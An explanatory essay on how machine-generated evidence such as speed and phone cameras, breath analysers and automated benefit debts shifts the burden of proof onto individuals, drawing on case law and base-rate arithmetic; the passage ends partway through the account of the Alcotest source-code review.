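# How Automated Evidence Shifts the Burden of Proof onto Individuals

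## What a burden of proof is and how a machine can move it

A burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed fact, together with the risk of losing if the proof falls short. Courts, tax offices, benefit agencies and universities all rely on some version of it because they have to decide cases in which nobody can be certain what happened. Much of the evidence in those cases is now machine-generated, meaning that it is a reading, record, score or classification that a device or program produces and that someone uses to prove a fact. Examples include a speed camera's photograph, a breath analyser's reading, a debt calculated by a benefits computer, and a score from software that estimates whether an AI system wrote a student's essay. Sometimes the law requires the accused person to disprove such evidence. Quite often the burden formally stays with the accuser but shifts to the accused in practice.

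### The terms, in a dispute over a kettle

Suppose a woman buys a kettle that stops heating after four months. She asks the shop to repair it, but the manager thinks she dropped it. An engineer finds a broken element but cannot tell whether it was weak from the start or broke in a fall.

Who wins depends on who bears the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the decision-maker of a fact or lose on that point. British consumer law puts this burden on the shop for the first six months. If a fault appears in that time, the law treats it as having been there on delivery unless the trader proves otherwise or the assumption makes no sense for the goods (a loaf that is mouldy in month four was probably fine on delivery). The buyer of the kettle therefore gets her repair. *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, explains that after six months the buyer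 has to prove the fault was there on delivery. With the same kettle and the same engineer's report, she would lose in month seven.

The six-month rule is a rebuttable presumption, which means the decision-maker treats a fact as true until someone brings enough evidence against it. The amount of evidence needed varies. The kettle rule requires the trader to prove that the presumed fact is false. Under one American theory of civil presumptions, nicknamed the "bursting bubble", the other side only has to produce some contrary evidence. The presumption then drops out, and the burden of persuasion stays with the side that had it originally.

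Even with the presumption on her side, the buyer must bring some evidence, such as the kettle, a receipt or a date. The duty to put forward some evidence before a point needs considering is called the burden of production. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, a law librarian's answer to the public, describes the threshold as enough evidence to give a rational basis for a finding in that party's favour, which lawyers call a prima facie case.

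The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden, is how sure the decision-maker must be. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, gives the two main standards: in most civil disputes a party must show that its account is more likely than not, while a criminal court may convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. Which standard applies can decide a case. In *In re Winship* (1970), a New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge acknowledged that the evidence might not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, but state law for juveniles required only that it be more likely than not. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the finding.

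The burden of proof can also decide a case, though not often. In the dispute that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents in Maryland challenged a school district's education plan for their disabled son. The hearing judge called the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered, called the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents and remarked that very few cases are so evenly balanced.

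The burden of persuasion is more than the tie-breaker that remark suggests, because it also matters when one side has no evidence. If someone receives a benefits debt for a year in which she kept no payslips, the computer's figure is the only evidence, and she loses if the decision-maker accepts it as a starting point.

### Why the accuser usually has to prove the case

Criminal law starts from the presumption of innocence. *Presumption of innocence*, a summary of European Court of Human Rights case law that the court's registry updated in August 2025, lists what the principle requires: judges must not start with the idea that the accused committed the offence, the prosecution bears the burden of proof, and any doubt benefits the accused.

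In *Winship* Justice Harlan, agreeing with the majority, argued that any standard of proof trades one kind of error against another. A lower standard frees fewer guilty people and convicts more innocent ones. In a civil suit for money the two errors seem about equally bad, so "more likely than not" is a sensible rule. In a criminal trial convicting the innocent is far worse. The jurist William Blackstone's ratio of ten to one makes it ten times as bad as acquitting the guilty. If *p* is the probability that the accused is guilty, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − *p*) from convicting and *p* from acquitting. Convicting therefore does less expected harm only when *p* is greater than 10 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Ross rounds this to 90% and notes that surveys of judges give roughly the same figure.

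Carolina Academic Press' *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), a section of an American evidence textbook, lists possession of the evidence as one of the three main grounds for placing a burden, alongside policy and probabilities. The parents in *Schaffer* relied on this ground because the school knew far more than they did. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their argument because Congress had already addressed the imbalance by letting parents see every record the school held on their child and get an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's own. The Court wrote that they did not have to fight "without an expert with the firepower to match the opposition". When the accused person has no such access, as is usual for someone facing a proprietary machine, the same reasoning supports placing the burden on the party that holds the evidence.

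Saving courts needless work is the weakest of the usual reasons for making claimants prove their claims. The legal scholar Hay argues in the *Indiana Law Journal* that it would be cheaper to make defendants disprove them, because a claimant who expects a trial has no reason to bring a claim she knows is bad, and so most claims are good. The argument depends on claims being costly to bring. An agency whose computer can issue thousands of notices at almost no cost, and which expects few of them to reach a hearing, has much less reason to hold back the bad ones.

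The law's sharpest departure from the normal rule is the reverse onus, which makes the accused prove a point the accuser would normally have to prove. Under British law, it is an offence to be in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit, but drivers have a defence if they prove there was no likelihood of their driving while still over the limit. In *Sheldrake* (2004), the House of Lords confirmed that the driver must prove this on the balance of probabilities, whereas a lower court had required him only to produce some evidence of it. *Sheldrake Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof* (Glover, 2006) quotes Lord Carswell's reason, that the driver is "the person best placed to know" whether he was going to drive.

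The standing objection to a reverse onus, from Canada's Chief Justice Dickson, is that it lets a court convict someone whose guilt it reasonably doubts. A driver is still convicted if the judge thinks there is a 45% chance that his defence is true. Glover answers that people who choose a lawful but dangerous activity that the state licenses can be taken to accept the burden along with the licence. That seems fair enough for motorists, but it is hard to see how it applies to someone claiming unemployment benefit or handing in an essay.

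European human rights law allows such rules within limits. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a man had collected a trunk at a Paris airport with 10 kg of cannabis hidden inside. A French appeal court acquitted him of importing drugs because a parcel of food in his name had turned up in Brussels and he might honestly have taken the wrong luggage. It upheld his smuggling conviction because customs law presumed that anyone possessing contraband was liable. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, but required states to keep presumptions within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. It has since treated an unattainable burden on the accused as a problem in itself.

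### Four routes by which a machine moves the burden

A machine can shift the burden of proof most directly when courts presume that it worked. The legal commentator David Allen Green wrote in 2023 that English courts presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Prosecutors had to show this themselves until Parliament repealed the provision requiring it, section 69, in 1999. Green accepts that trials would be unmanageable without presumptions, but he argues that this one does harm if it is unrealistic or if it cannot realistically be rebutted. The Post Office's prosecution of its branch managers, based on figures from its Horizon accounting system, shows this harm.

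A machine can also move the burden of proof when the law defines the wrong as a quantity that has to be measured. In Britain, a driver commits the drink-driving offence if the proportion of alcohol in his breath, blood or urine exceeds a limit, whether or not he is drunk. No witness can see that proportion, so evidence that he walked straight and drove well is irrelevant, or at best an indirect hint that the reading was wrong. Something similar happened outside criminal law under Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for raising welfare debts, which treated the sum it calculated as owed until the person showed otherwise.

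Procedure can shift the burden onto an individual without any rule of evidence. An agency sends a notice with a deadline and treats the matter as admitted if the recipient does not reply. Nobody then weighs the machine's finding, so it makes no difference who carries the burden of persuasion. Without such rules, anyone could defeat a claim by ignoring it, but people also fail to reply because they have moved or did not understand the letter. MiDAS, the system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud, is an example.

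The last route changes no legal rule but creates a practical burden, meaning that a person has to disprove a finding in practice even though the law still places the burden on the other side. This happens when checking the machine costs more than the fine, or when the code and data are secret. Roth, in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, explains why ordinary trial safeguards do little to help. American courts mostly admit evidence and trust the parties to attack it, chiefly by cross-examination, but a machine cannot be cross-examined. Its programmer can testify, but can explain only in broad terms how the machine reached a particular result. Roth would therefore require independent testing of the software before any court relies on it. Her example is *State v. Chun*, New Jersey's litigation over a breath analyser. A defence expert found errors in the code,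 which few defendants could have managed, but the readings stayed in evidence partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that an error had caused a false reading in that case.

One speeding notice can shift the burden in several of these ways at once, through a presumption that the camera worked, an offence defined solely by the vehicle's speed, and a deadline for objecting.

### How likely a flagged person is to be guilty

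Whether this is unfair depends a good deal on how often the machine is right about the people it flags, which is different from its advertised accuracy.

Three quantities matter. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the machine wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all cases checked that are in fact guilty. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are in fact guilty, and it is the one a decision-maker needs. Write *b* for the base rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *s* for the share of guilty people the machine catches. Then:

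positive predictive value = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The top line counts the guilty people flagged. The bottom line adds the innocent people flagged.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 people are guilty, and a machine flags 90% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent. It flags 180 guilty people and 98 innocent ones, so about 65% of the people flagged are guilty. If only 0.5% of the 10,000 were guilty, the same machine would flag 45 guilty people and about 100 innocent ones, and only about 31% of the people flagged would be guilty.

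| | 2% guilty | 0.5% guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people | 200 | 50 |
| Guilty people flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Innocent people flagged | 98 | about 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 31% |
| Share of all 10,000 sorted correctly | 98.8% | 99.0% |

The machine has not changed, but most of the people it flags are now innocent. Overall accuracy, in the bottom row, rose slightly even though a flag is half as likely to be correct, because most of the machine's correct results are innocent people it did not flag. A machine that never flagged anybody would be 99.5% accurate on the second population.

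A person flagged by a machine that is "99% accurate" is not necessarily 99% likely to be guilty. Accuracy is the chance that the machine gives the right result, given what the person did. The chance that a flagged person is guilty also depends on the base rate, which is the share of people tested who are guilty. Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time about both guilty and innocent people, and one person in a hundred is guilty. Among 10,000 people, it flags 99 of the 100 guilty and 99 of the 9,900 innocent, so a flagged person is as likely to be innocent as guilty.

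Philosophers of law dispute whether bare statistics can ever count as proof. If a flag alone can, the 65% in the first example would meet the "more likely than not" standard but fall well short of Blackstone's 91%. For a flag to reach 91% by itself, the false positive rate would have to drop from 1% to about 0.18% in the first population and about 0.045% in the second, which means flagging roughly one innocent person in 2,200.

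Other evidence can close the gap. An officer who tests only drivers he has seen swerving has a much higher base rate than one who tests every car at a roadblock, so the same reading is stronger evidence. But the base rate is often a guess. No university knows what share of its essays come from AI systems, and a student needs that figure, along with the rate at which a detector flags human writing, to judge how strong the evidence from a flag is. The detector's maker or the university may have tested how often it flags human writing, but the student has no way to do so.

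## Traffic cameras: the registered owner must answer

A speed camera is easier to check than a program that judges essays, because speed is a physical quantity a second instrument can measure. Traffic cameras are therefore about the best case for relying on a machine. Even so, the person who gets the notice has to do part of the prosecution's work by identifying the driver, because a number plate and a speed do not show who that was.

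### From the roadside to the letterbox

In Britain, a speed camera measures a vehicle's speed by radar, by sensors in the road or by timing the vehicle between two points. The Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022) requires an automatic camera to check the speed by a second, independent method, for instance from two photographs taken a known time apart. If the two results differ by more than 10%, the system must reject the case.

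Software finds the number plate in the image and reads its characters. An operator must verify the record before it can leave the viewing system, and an officer can consider extenuating circumstances before deciding whether to prosecute.

The police then write to the car's registered keeper, the person named in the licensing agency's records, who is usually but not always the owner. *Good to talk?* (Burns, 2007) describes one notice in which the police said they meant to prosecute the driver and gave the keeper 28 days to supply the driver's name and address. Ignoring the notice is itself an offence. If the keeper admits to driving, the police usually offer a speed awareness course or a fixed penalty, and a driver who declines both goes to court. Drivers who accept either offer never see anyone test the speed reading.

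### Type approval, calibration and the margin

British law does not let a court convict a driver of speeding based only on one witness's opinion of the speed, but a record from an approved camera needs no corroboration. Courts can rely on the camera because of type approval, the official testing of a device model before police may rely on it in prosecutions. Under the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, a court can admit a camera's record if the government has approved the model, the police have met any conditions of the approval, and a signed certificate explains how the device produced the record.

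The manufacturer pays an independent laboratory to test the device. The Home Office's *Amendments to the speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2024) requires testers to take at least 500 measurements with the second speed check, in the least favourable set-up, and compare them with a reference instrument accurate to within 1 mph. A device fails if it shows a reading outside its permitted error, or any reading when no measurement should be possible. This is a much better basis for trust than the general English presumption that a computer was working, because it rests on actual tests. But the laboratory tests one or more examples of a model, so its results cannot show that the unit on a particular bridge still works six years later, or that an upgrade has not broken something.

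Annual calibration checks whether each camera has stayed accurate as it ages. An engineer compares the camera with equipment whose accuracy is traceable to national standards, and the police force receives a certificate. Until 2025 the certificate had to name the person who did the calibration. It now names the person who authorised it, who must keep records that trace back to the engineer. Some forces publish their certificates online. Avon and Somerset Police's *Speed camera certificates* provides them along with the approval documents for its camera models, so drivers there can check both before deciding whether to contest an allegation.

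Police forces have also traditionally allowed a margin of 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which puts the threshold in a 30 mph zone at 35. Auto Express reports that a group of British parliamentarians has asked forces to drop the margin, arguing that it teaches drivers that a little speeding is acceptable. But the margin protects people from small measurement errors. A camera that reads 2 mph too high would report 31 for a driver doing 29, but with the threshold at 35 it would catch nobody driving below 33. A margin doesn't help a driver if the camera measures her speed correctly and compares it with the wrong limit.

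### O'Halloran and the duty to name the driver

In April 2000 a camera on the M11 motorway caught Gerard O'Halloran's car at 69 mph, where a temporary limit of 40 applied. Another camera caught Idris Francis's car at 47 in a 30 zone the next year. The police sent both men the usual notice. O'Halloran answered that he had been driving, and then tried without success to keep that answer out of his trial. The magistrates fined him £100 with £150 costs and put six penalty points on his licence. Francis refused to answer, citing his right to silence. His refusal brought him a £750 fine, £250 costs and three points, so silence cost him four times as much money. (Parliament has since raised the points for refusing to six.)

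Both men went to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgment in *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007) remains the main European authority on camera notices. They relied on the privilege against self-incrimination, the right not to be forced to help convict oneself. They had a strong precedent in *Heaney and McGuinness v. Ireland* (2000), where the same court found that Ireland had violated this right by jailing two men who refused to account for their movements after a bombing. Speeding seemed a weaker justification than terrorism for making a suspect talk.

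The court nonetheless rejected the complaints by 15 votes to two. It held that the right to silence is not absolute, and it considered how the state applied the pressure, what safeguards existed and how the prosecution used the answer. The majority accepted that the compulsion was direct, but reasoned that cars can cause grave injury and that people who choose to keep one have accepted the rules that come with it. The police could ask only who was driving. A keeper also had a defence if he showed that he did not know who was driving and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. The prosecution still had to prove the speeding offence beyond reasonable doubt.

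In a typical camera case, the prosecution must prove how fast the car was going and who was driving. The camera's record proves the speed without corroboration, and the keeper's own reply proves who was driving. The prosecution always bears the burden of persuasion, but it may not need a single witness who saw the car. The defence for keepers who don't know who was driving also puts the burden of proof on them, which lawyers call a reverse onus. A couple who share a car and can't remember which of them drove home on a Tuesday three weeks ago have to show that they made a reasonable effort to find out.

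Judges Pavlovschi and Myjer dissented in *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom*. Pavlovschi wrote that the case was "not just about police cameras and speed traps" but about the basic elements of a fair trial. The number of speeding offences did not sway him, because he thought that if so many people break a prohibition, there is probably something wrong with it. That seems too quick, since plenty of people also drive after drinking. The dissenters have a stronger argument from the court's own precedents, because the majority's reasoning makes the strength of the right depend on the kind of activity the suspect was engaged in.

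The majority's result is tolerable mostly because the police ask for so little. The keeper can name the driver in one line and nearly always knows who it was. The court had put a similar Austrian complaint on hold while it decided O'Halloran's case, and in *Luckhof and Spanner v. Austria* (2008) it again found no violation.

### American tickets: a presumption for the picture, a bill for the owner

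California prosecutes the driver, as Britain does, but its red-light cameras photograph the driver's face as well as the plate, so the argument is about the picture rather than the keeper's silence. Carmen Goldsmith was fined $436 for running a red light in Inglewood in 2009. The evidence was several photographs and a 12-second video, and the prosecution's only witness was a police investigator who had not seen the car. Goldsmith argued that nobody had properly shown the images to be genuine. The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fine in *People v. Goldsmith* (Cantil-Sakauye, 2014).

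California's evidence code presumes that a printed image accurately represents what the machine stored. This is a "bursting bubble" presumption, which would have dropped out if Goldsmith had produced evidence that the images were unreliable, but she produced none. She also argued that the images were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof. The court rejected this argument because hearsay rules apply to statements by people. The California law firm Greg Hill & Associates points out that this also leaves nobody to cross-examine.

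A driver can rebut the presumption that camera evidence is accurate. In *People v. Rekte* (2015), a motorist called an expert who testified that the camera site did not comply with the state's manual on traffic signals, and the appeal court reversed his conviction. But an expert will usually charge far more than the $436 fine. California also imposes some checks before any driver gets a ticket, which are useful because no individual has to pay for them. The California Supreme Court's *People v. Goldsmith* lists them, including a minimum length for the yellow light, a public hearing before the city signs a camera contract, and 30 days of warning notices at each new camera junction.

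Many American states avoid the question of who was driving by sending the owner a civil penalty. In New York City, state law allows a fine of up to $50 for driving more than 10 mph over the limit in a school speed zone, and the city has over 2,000 cameras, according to the City Comptroller's *Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* (2024). The owner must pay no matter who was driving, and the ticket adds no points to anyone's licence. An owner can avoid the fine by showing, for instance, that the car had been stolen.

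Owner liability does not compel anyone to confess, and a mistake leaves the owner with a $50 ticket instead of a criminal conviction. The European Court accepted a similar Dutch rule in 2004. But owners pay for what other people did, and hardly anyone will give up a morning's wages to contest a $50 ticket. Few errors therefore reach a judge, so a city has to find them itself, and it may not be well placed to do so. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* found that the city had overpaid its contractor, Verra, by $107,483 for cameras that were relocated, inactive or offline, and that Verra's bills did not list the cameras they covered.

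### Baltimore: one ticket in ten

Baltimore used the owner-pays model, with $40 tickets. A contractor, Xerox State and Local Solutions, owned and ran the cameras. In 2012 reporters at the *Baltimore Sun* began checking individual tickets, which they could do without access to the software because each ticket came with two time-stamped photographs. The city used one pair, taken 1.4 seconds apart, as evidence that an SUV was going 45 mph. At that speed a car travels about 92 feet in 1.4 seconds. Judging by the marks on the road, the SUV had moved about 14 feet, which means it was going roughly 7 mph. British rules build this same second check into the camera.

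The *Sun* found at least seven of the city's 83 cameras prone to such errors. CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014) reported that Xerox admitted to five and shut them down, and that the city put the overall error rate at 0.25%. A consultant, URS Corp., then reviewed the 2012 tickets for the city. *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates* (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014) revealed that URS had put the error rate at more than 10%, forty times the official figure. The city had received those findings the previous April and had refused to show them to members of its council.

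At a 10% error rate, one ticketed owner in ten had done nothing wrong. The city issued about 700,000 tickets that year, and the reporters calculated that it might have wrongly charged $2.8 million, in a passage reproduced in Techdirt's *Secret Audit Of Baltimore's Speed Cams Says Up To 70,000 Tickets Were Issued In Error In 2012 Alone* (2014). Some cameras were much worse than average. WORLD's *Speed trap flap snares Baltimore officials* gives error rates of 45% for one and 58% for another. A ticket from the second camera was more likely to be wrong than right, so on its own it could not meet even the civil standard of proof.

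The Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014) called the audit inconclusive and pointed out that officials had taken the cameras offline, cancelled wrong tickets and paid refunds. The criticism may be fair about the exact percentage, but it does not explain why an owner deciding in 2013 whether to contest a ticket should have had only the figure of a quarter of one per cent to go on.

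Baltimore later restarted the programme. A campaign site's article, *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets*, cites a comptroller's report that implied an error rate of at least 2.9% over ten months. Cameras also do some good. NYU's *Speed cameras across Baltimore are issuing fewer tickets* reports that fines and crashes in the city both fell by 30% between 2021 and 2025, though the cameras may not have caused the whole decline.

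### England: the right speed and the wrong limit

On some English motorways and major A roads, electronic signs change the speed limit according to traffic, and cameras enforce the limit shown. A new limit must be displayed for at least a minute before cameras may enforce it. After an upgrade in 2019, some cameras and signs were slightly out of sync, so a driver doing 58 mph just after the limit rose from 50 to 60 could get a speeding notice.

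The roads minister disclosed the fault to Parliament in December 2025. Lightwood, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, put the number of wrong activations at about 2,650 since 2021, out of some 6 million on the affected cameras. That is about one in 2,300, and not all the wrong activations led to a penalty. The rate is much lower than Baltimore's, but it includes millions of drivers the fault could not have affected. The cameras went wrong only around a change of speed limit, so the chance of an error was much higher for someone photographed at that moment. Lightwood also stressed that the cameras cover only 0.2% of English roads. *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) puts their coverage at 10% of the motorways and major A roads run by National Highways, a government company.

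The fault came to light because a driver on the M5 challenged a speeding allegation. Auto Express' *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined in major UK speed camera malfunction* reports that Avon and Somerset Police first raised it in January 2025. National Highways told the transport department in September, and told ministers in October that the problem was national. On 17 October it had its supplier stop sending variable-speed data to the police. Police chiefs then told forces to cancel every case in progress that relied on this data, whether or not the fault had affected it, which meant calling off tens of thousands of speed awareness courses. The public learned of the fault in mid-December.

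In the meantime, a wrongly accused driver needed the log of when the sign changed and when the camera followed. The camera model had type approval, and Avon and Somerset's website carried calibration certificates for the M4 and M5 cameras of this type. Those certificates showed that the device measured speed accurately, which was not the problem. When one person asked National Highways for sign and camera data for a particular place and time on the A1, it refused on law-enforcement grounds. The British information regulator upheld the refusal in ICO's *National Highways (formerly Highways England Company Limited)* (2025), a decision dated the same day as the minister's statement. The regulator's caution is understandable, because a freedom-of-information release is open to everyone. A defendant can instead ask the prosecution for such records, but only by turning down the course or fixed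 penalty and risking a larger fine and costs.

Once officials admitted the fault, the state took on most of the work of correcting it. The government's guidance page, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, said drivers did not need to do anything and that those affected would be contacted directly. Lightwood promised refunds and the removal of penalty points. Drivers still bore the burden of claiming for knock-on losses, such as higher insurance premiums. In January 2026, Lightwood told Parliament in *Speed Limits* that National Highways would consider these claims case by case.

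The independent Westall review, published in November 2026, found ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem. Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, quotes its list of failings, including incorrect assumptions about cause and scale, and "voices not heard". He also reports that further testing had found a possible second fault from the same 2019 upgrade. The Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval, and National Highways is ending its enforcement contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility. Jervis reported in *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* (2026) that the loss of approval leaves 154 cameras unusable for catching speeding drivers. For nearly seven years after the upgrade, the approval had allowed courts to accept the cameras' records without corroboration.

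### Cameras that look for phones and seatbelts

Newer cameras photograph drivers through the windscreen, and software trained on earlier images picks out those that seem to show a phone in the hand or an unfastened belt. These cameras lack much of what made speed cameras trustworthy. A laboratory can check a radar reading against a better speedmeter, but the judgement that an object is a phone can only be checked by looking at the picture again. A tolerance margin is also hard to apply, because a driver is either holding a phone or not.

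New South Wales, the Australian state that pioneered these cameras, made up for the uncertainty with a 2019 law. If a camera's photograph shows a driver holding an object, the object is presumed to be a phone unless the driver shows that it was something else. The argument for this, which the House of Lords accepted for drunk drivers in parked cars, is that the driver is best placed to know the facts. But a driver who knows he was holding a wallet may be unable to prove it when the notice arrives weeks later. Phone records will not clear him, because holding a phone is an offence even if he makes no call. If the photograph is too unclear to show what he was holding, he needs other proof and may have only his word.

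Phone-detection cameras sometimes flag drivers who are holding nothing. In 2023 a Dutch driver, Tim Hansen, received a €380 fine for using a phone at the wheel. When he looked up the photograph, he saw himself scratching his head with an empty hand. The software had flagged the picture, and the officer who checked it had agreed. Hansen could at least see the image and contest the fine, but he faced a wait of up to 26 weeks for an answer.

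Human checking matters more for phone cameras than for speed cameras. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a million cars pass and one driver in 500 is holding a phone. The software catches 95% of those 2,000 drivers and wrongly flags one innocent driver in 200, so it sends the checkers 1,900 pictures of guilty drivers and 4,990 of innocent ones. If the checkers approve every picture of a guilty driver and reject 95% of the others, about 250 innocent drivers still get fines, nearly 12% of everyone fined. Rejecting 99% would bring that down to about 50 drivers, or under 3%. How far a driver should trust the fine therefore depends on how often checkers approve pictures of innocent drivers, and experiments on people who review machine output give reason to worry about that rate.

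Queensland's auditor-general reported in 2025 that people review flagged images there before any fine is issued, but that the transport department had not fully assessed the system's ethical risks. In Britain, the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety wants the law changed to allow more automated detection, provided that a human verifies each case and operators are open about accuracy. Geoff Collins, who runs the British arm of camera maker Acusensus, welcomed the proposals in Highways News' *Enforcement expert hopes road safety review will take up PACTS recommendations*. For that openness to be useful to drivers, operators would have to disclose how many flagged images reviewers reject and how many fines are overturned on appeal.

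## Breath tests: when the reading is the offence

Unlike a speed camera, a breath analyser often does not directly measure what the law limits. Many drink-driving laws limit the alcohol in a driver's blood, but the machine samples only breath and has to convert the reading. The result can convict a driver with no other evidence. Drivers have therefore challenged the conversion, the software and the maintenance of the machines, and maintenance turned out to matter most.

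### From infrared light to a blood-alcohol figure

Alcohol passes from the blood into the air in the lungs, so air from deep in the lungs carries an amount that roughly tracks the amount in the blood. The driver blows into a small chamber with an infrared source at one end and a detector at the other. Alcohol absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths, so the more alcohol the chamber holds, the less light arrives. If *I₀* is the light that gets through clean air and *I* the light that gets through the breath, then:

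concentration = ln(*I₀* / *I*) / (*k* × *L*)

*L* is the length of the light's path and *k* is a constant for alcohol at that wavelength. In practice, technicians calibrate the machine by filling the chamber with vapour of a known strength and adjusting it until the reading matches.

The Alcotest, a Draeger machine that New Jersey adopted in the 2000s, adds a second measurement. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), it draws a little of the breath into a fuel cell, which turns the alcohol into an electric current. The procedure favours the driver. The operator must first watch the driver for 20 minutes, so that alcohol left in the mouth does not inflate the result. The driver then blows twice, which gives four readings, and the machine reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.089 becomes 0.08.

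The machine converts breath alcohol to blood alcohol by multiplying by 2,100. This assumes that 2,100 millilitres of breath hold as much alcohol as one millilitre of blood, but the true ratio varies from person to person. Suppose a driver's ratio is 1,700 to 1 and the machine shows 0.08, meaning 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. His true level is 0.08 × 1,700 / 2,100, or about 0.065, so the machine puts him at a limit of 0.08 when he is well under it. For someone whose ratio is 2,400 to 1, the machine understates the level, showing 0.07 when the blood contains 0.08.

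In *Chun* the defence asked the court to reject the 2,100 ratio. The court kept it because it understates the blood level of the vast majority of people, as one of the defence's own experts conceded, and because studies had found only a tiny number whom it would wrongly put over the limit. That is a good reason to use 2,100 for the population, but it doesn't help a driver whose ratio is 1,700. He could prove his own ratio only with a blood sample taken at about the same time as the breath test, and the alcohol has gone by the time he learns that he needs one.

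British law avoids the problem by setting a separate limit for breath, which the House of Lords' *DPP v McKeown* gives as 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres. Since the matching blood limit is 80 milligrams, Parliament in effect fixed a blood-to-breath ratio of about 2,300 to 1 for everybody, and a driver who reads 45 gains nothing by proving that his blood was under its own limit.

### From presumption to offence

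In 1951 New Jersey's legislature created a presumption that a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.15% was intoxicated, mainly so that prosecutors would no longer need expert testimony. It lowered the figure to 0.10% in 1977. In 1983 it made driving at 0.10% an offence in itself (a *per se* offence), and in 2003 it lowered the limit to 0.08%.

Until 1983 a driver could rebut the presumption by arguing that he drove well or was used to drinking. Since then, as in Britain, neither argument has been a defence. The legislature had scientific findings that almost all drivers drive worse at 0.10%, so most of those arguments were probably wrong. But the change also made small measurement errors decisive. Under the old law, a driver who tested at 0.10% when his true level was 0.09% could still use the other evidence in his defence, whereas under the new law the error is enough to convict him.

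The British offence had a gap at first, because the test comes after the driving. In 1971 a plumber who had been shaken by an accident won his case in the House of Lords, which ruled by four to one that the tests could not be used to convict a motorist who drank between driving and taking them. The New Zealand Press Association's *Breath test loophole* pointed out that a swig from a hip flask would be enough.

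The law now deals with this by requiring the court to assume that the driver's alcohol level at the time of the offence was no lower than in the specimen. The rule is section 15(2) of the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, quoted in a 2004 High Court judgment published by The National Archives. The driver can avoid this assumption only by proving that he drank after driving and would otherwise have been under the limit, which is another reverse onus.

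The assumption also applies to people whose alcohol level was still rising. Alcohol takes time to reach the blood, so someone who finishes two large whiskies and drives off at once may be under the limit when the police stop him and over it at the station an hour later. British law treats him as having been over it while driving. Without this rule, experts would have to calculate backwards in many cases, using absorption rates that vary widely between people and even in the same person from day to day. The driver did choose to drink just before driving, but the law convicts him of being over the limit at the wheel when he may have been under it.

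### What a British driver may still prove

The assumption covers only timing, not whether the machine measured the specimen correctly. On that question, English courts presume that a type-approved device is reliable. In *Cracknell v Willis* (1988) the House of Lords held that a driver can challenge this presumption with evidence of how much he drank, what he did before his arrest and what state he was in. He does not need direct evidence of a fault in the machine, which he would hardly ever have. If his evidence puts the reading in doubt, the magistrates must satisfy themselves that they can rely on the reading. Lord Griffiths expected them to look at such evidence "with a critical eye".

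This is a burden of production, and in principle a light one. A court held in 1999 that a driver does not always need an expert to show that a reading is inconsistent with what he drank. In practice, the difficulty is being believed. In a 2001 appeal on BAILII, a free archive of British judgments, the magistrates had agreed that a driver could rebut the presumption, but had found that the drinks he admitted to would have put him over the limit anyway.

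Challenging a whole model of machine is harder still. In another case that year, drivers relied on evidence that a model had failed Home Office standards for detecting mouth alcohol. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA), the High Court answered that the evidence must bear on the facts of the particular case, and that anyone who thinks the device generally unreliable should write to the Home Secretary. So a driver with good evidence against the whole model had to take it to the minister whose department approved it, while his own trial went ahead on the presumption. On software, *Challenging the breath testing and breath analysis devices*, a digest for lawyers, cites *Fearnley v DPP*, in which the driver had to produce evidence that the machine ran the wrong software before the prosecution had to prove that it ran the right one.

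Drivers used to have a better way to check a reading, and it was the only one that did not require a lawyer. If the lower of the two readings was no more than 50, they could insist on giving blood or urine instead, which was measured by a different method. Parliament abolished this right in 2015, partly because some drivers sobered up while they waited for the sample.

### Chun and the source code

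American drivers have gained more access to the machine's software. In *Chun*, twenty drivers asked for the Alcotest's source code, the human-readable instructions that make up its program. Draeger, the manufacturer, refused, saying the code was proprietary. The New Jersey Supreme Court had appointed a retired judge to hear the evidence. He could have counted the refusal against the Alcotest, but he went on without the code and found the device reliable. Draeger asked to join the case only after that finding, and the court used the opportunity to order a review of the code. Each side paid a software firm to read it.

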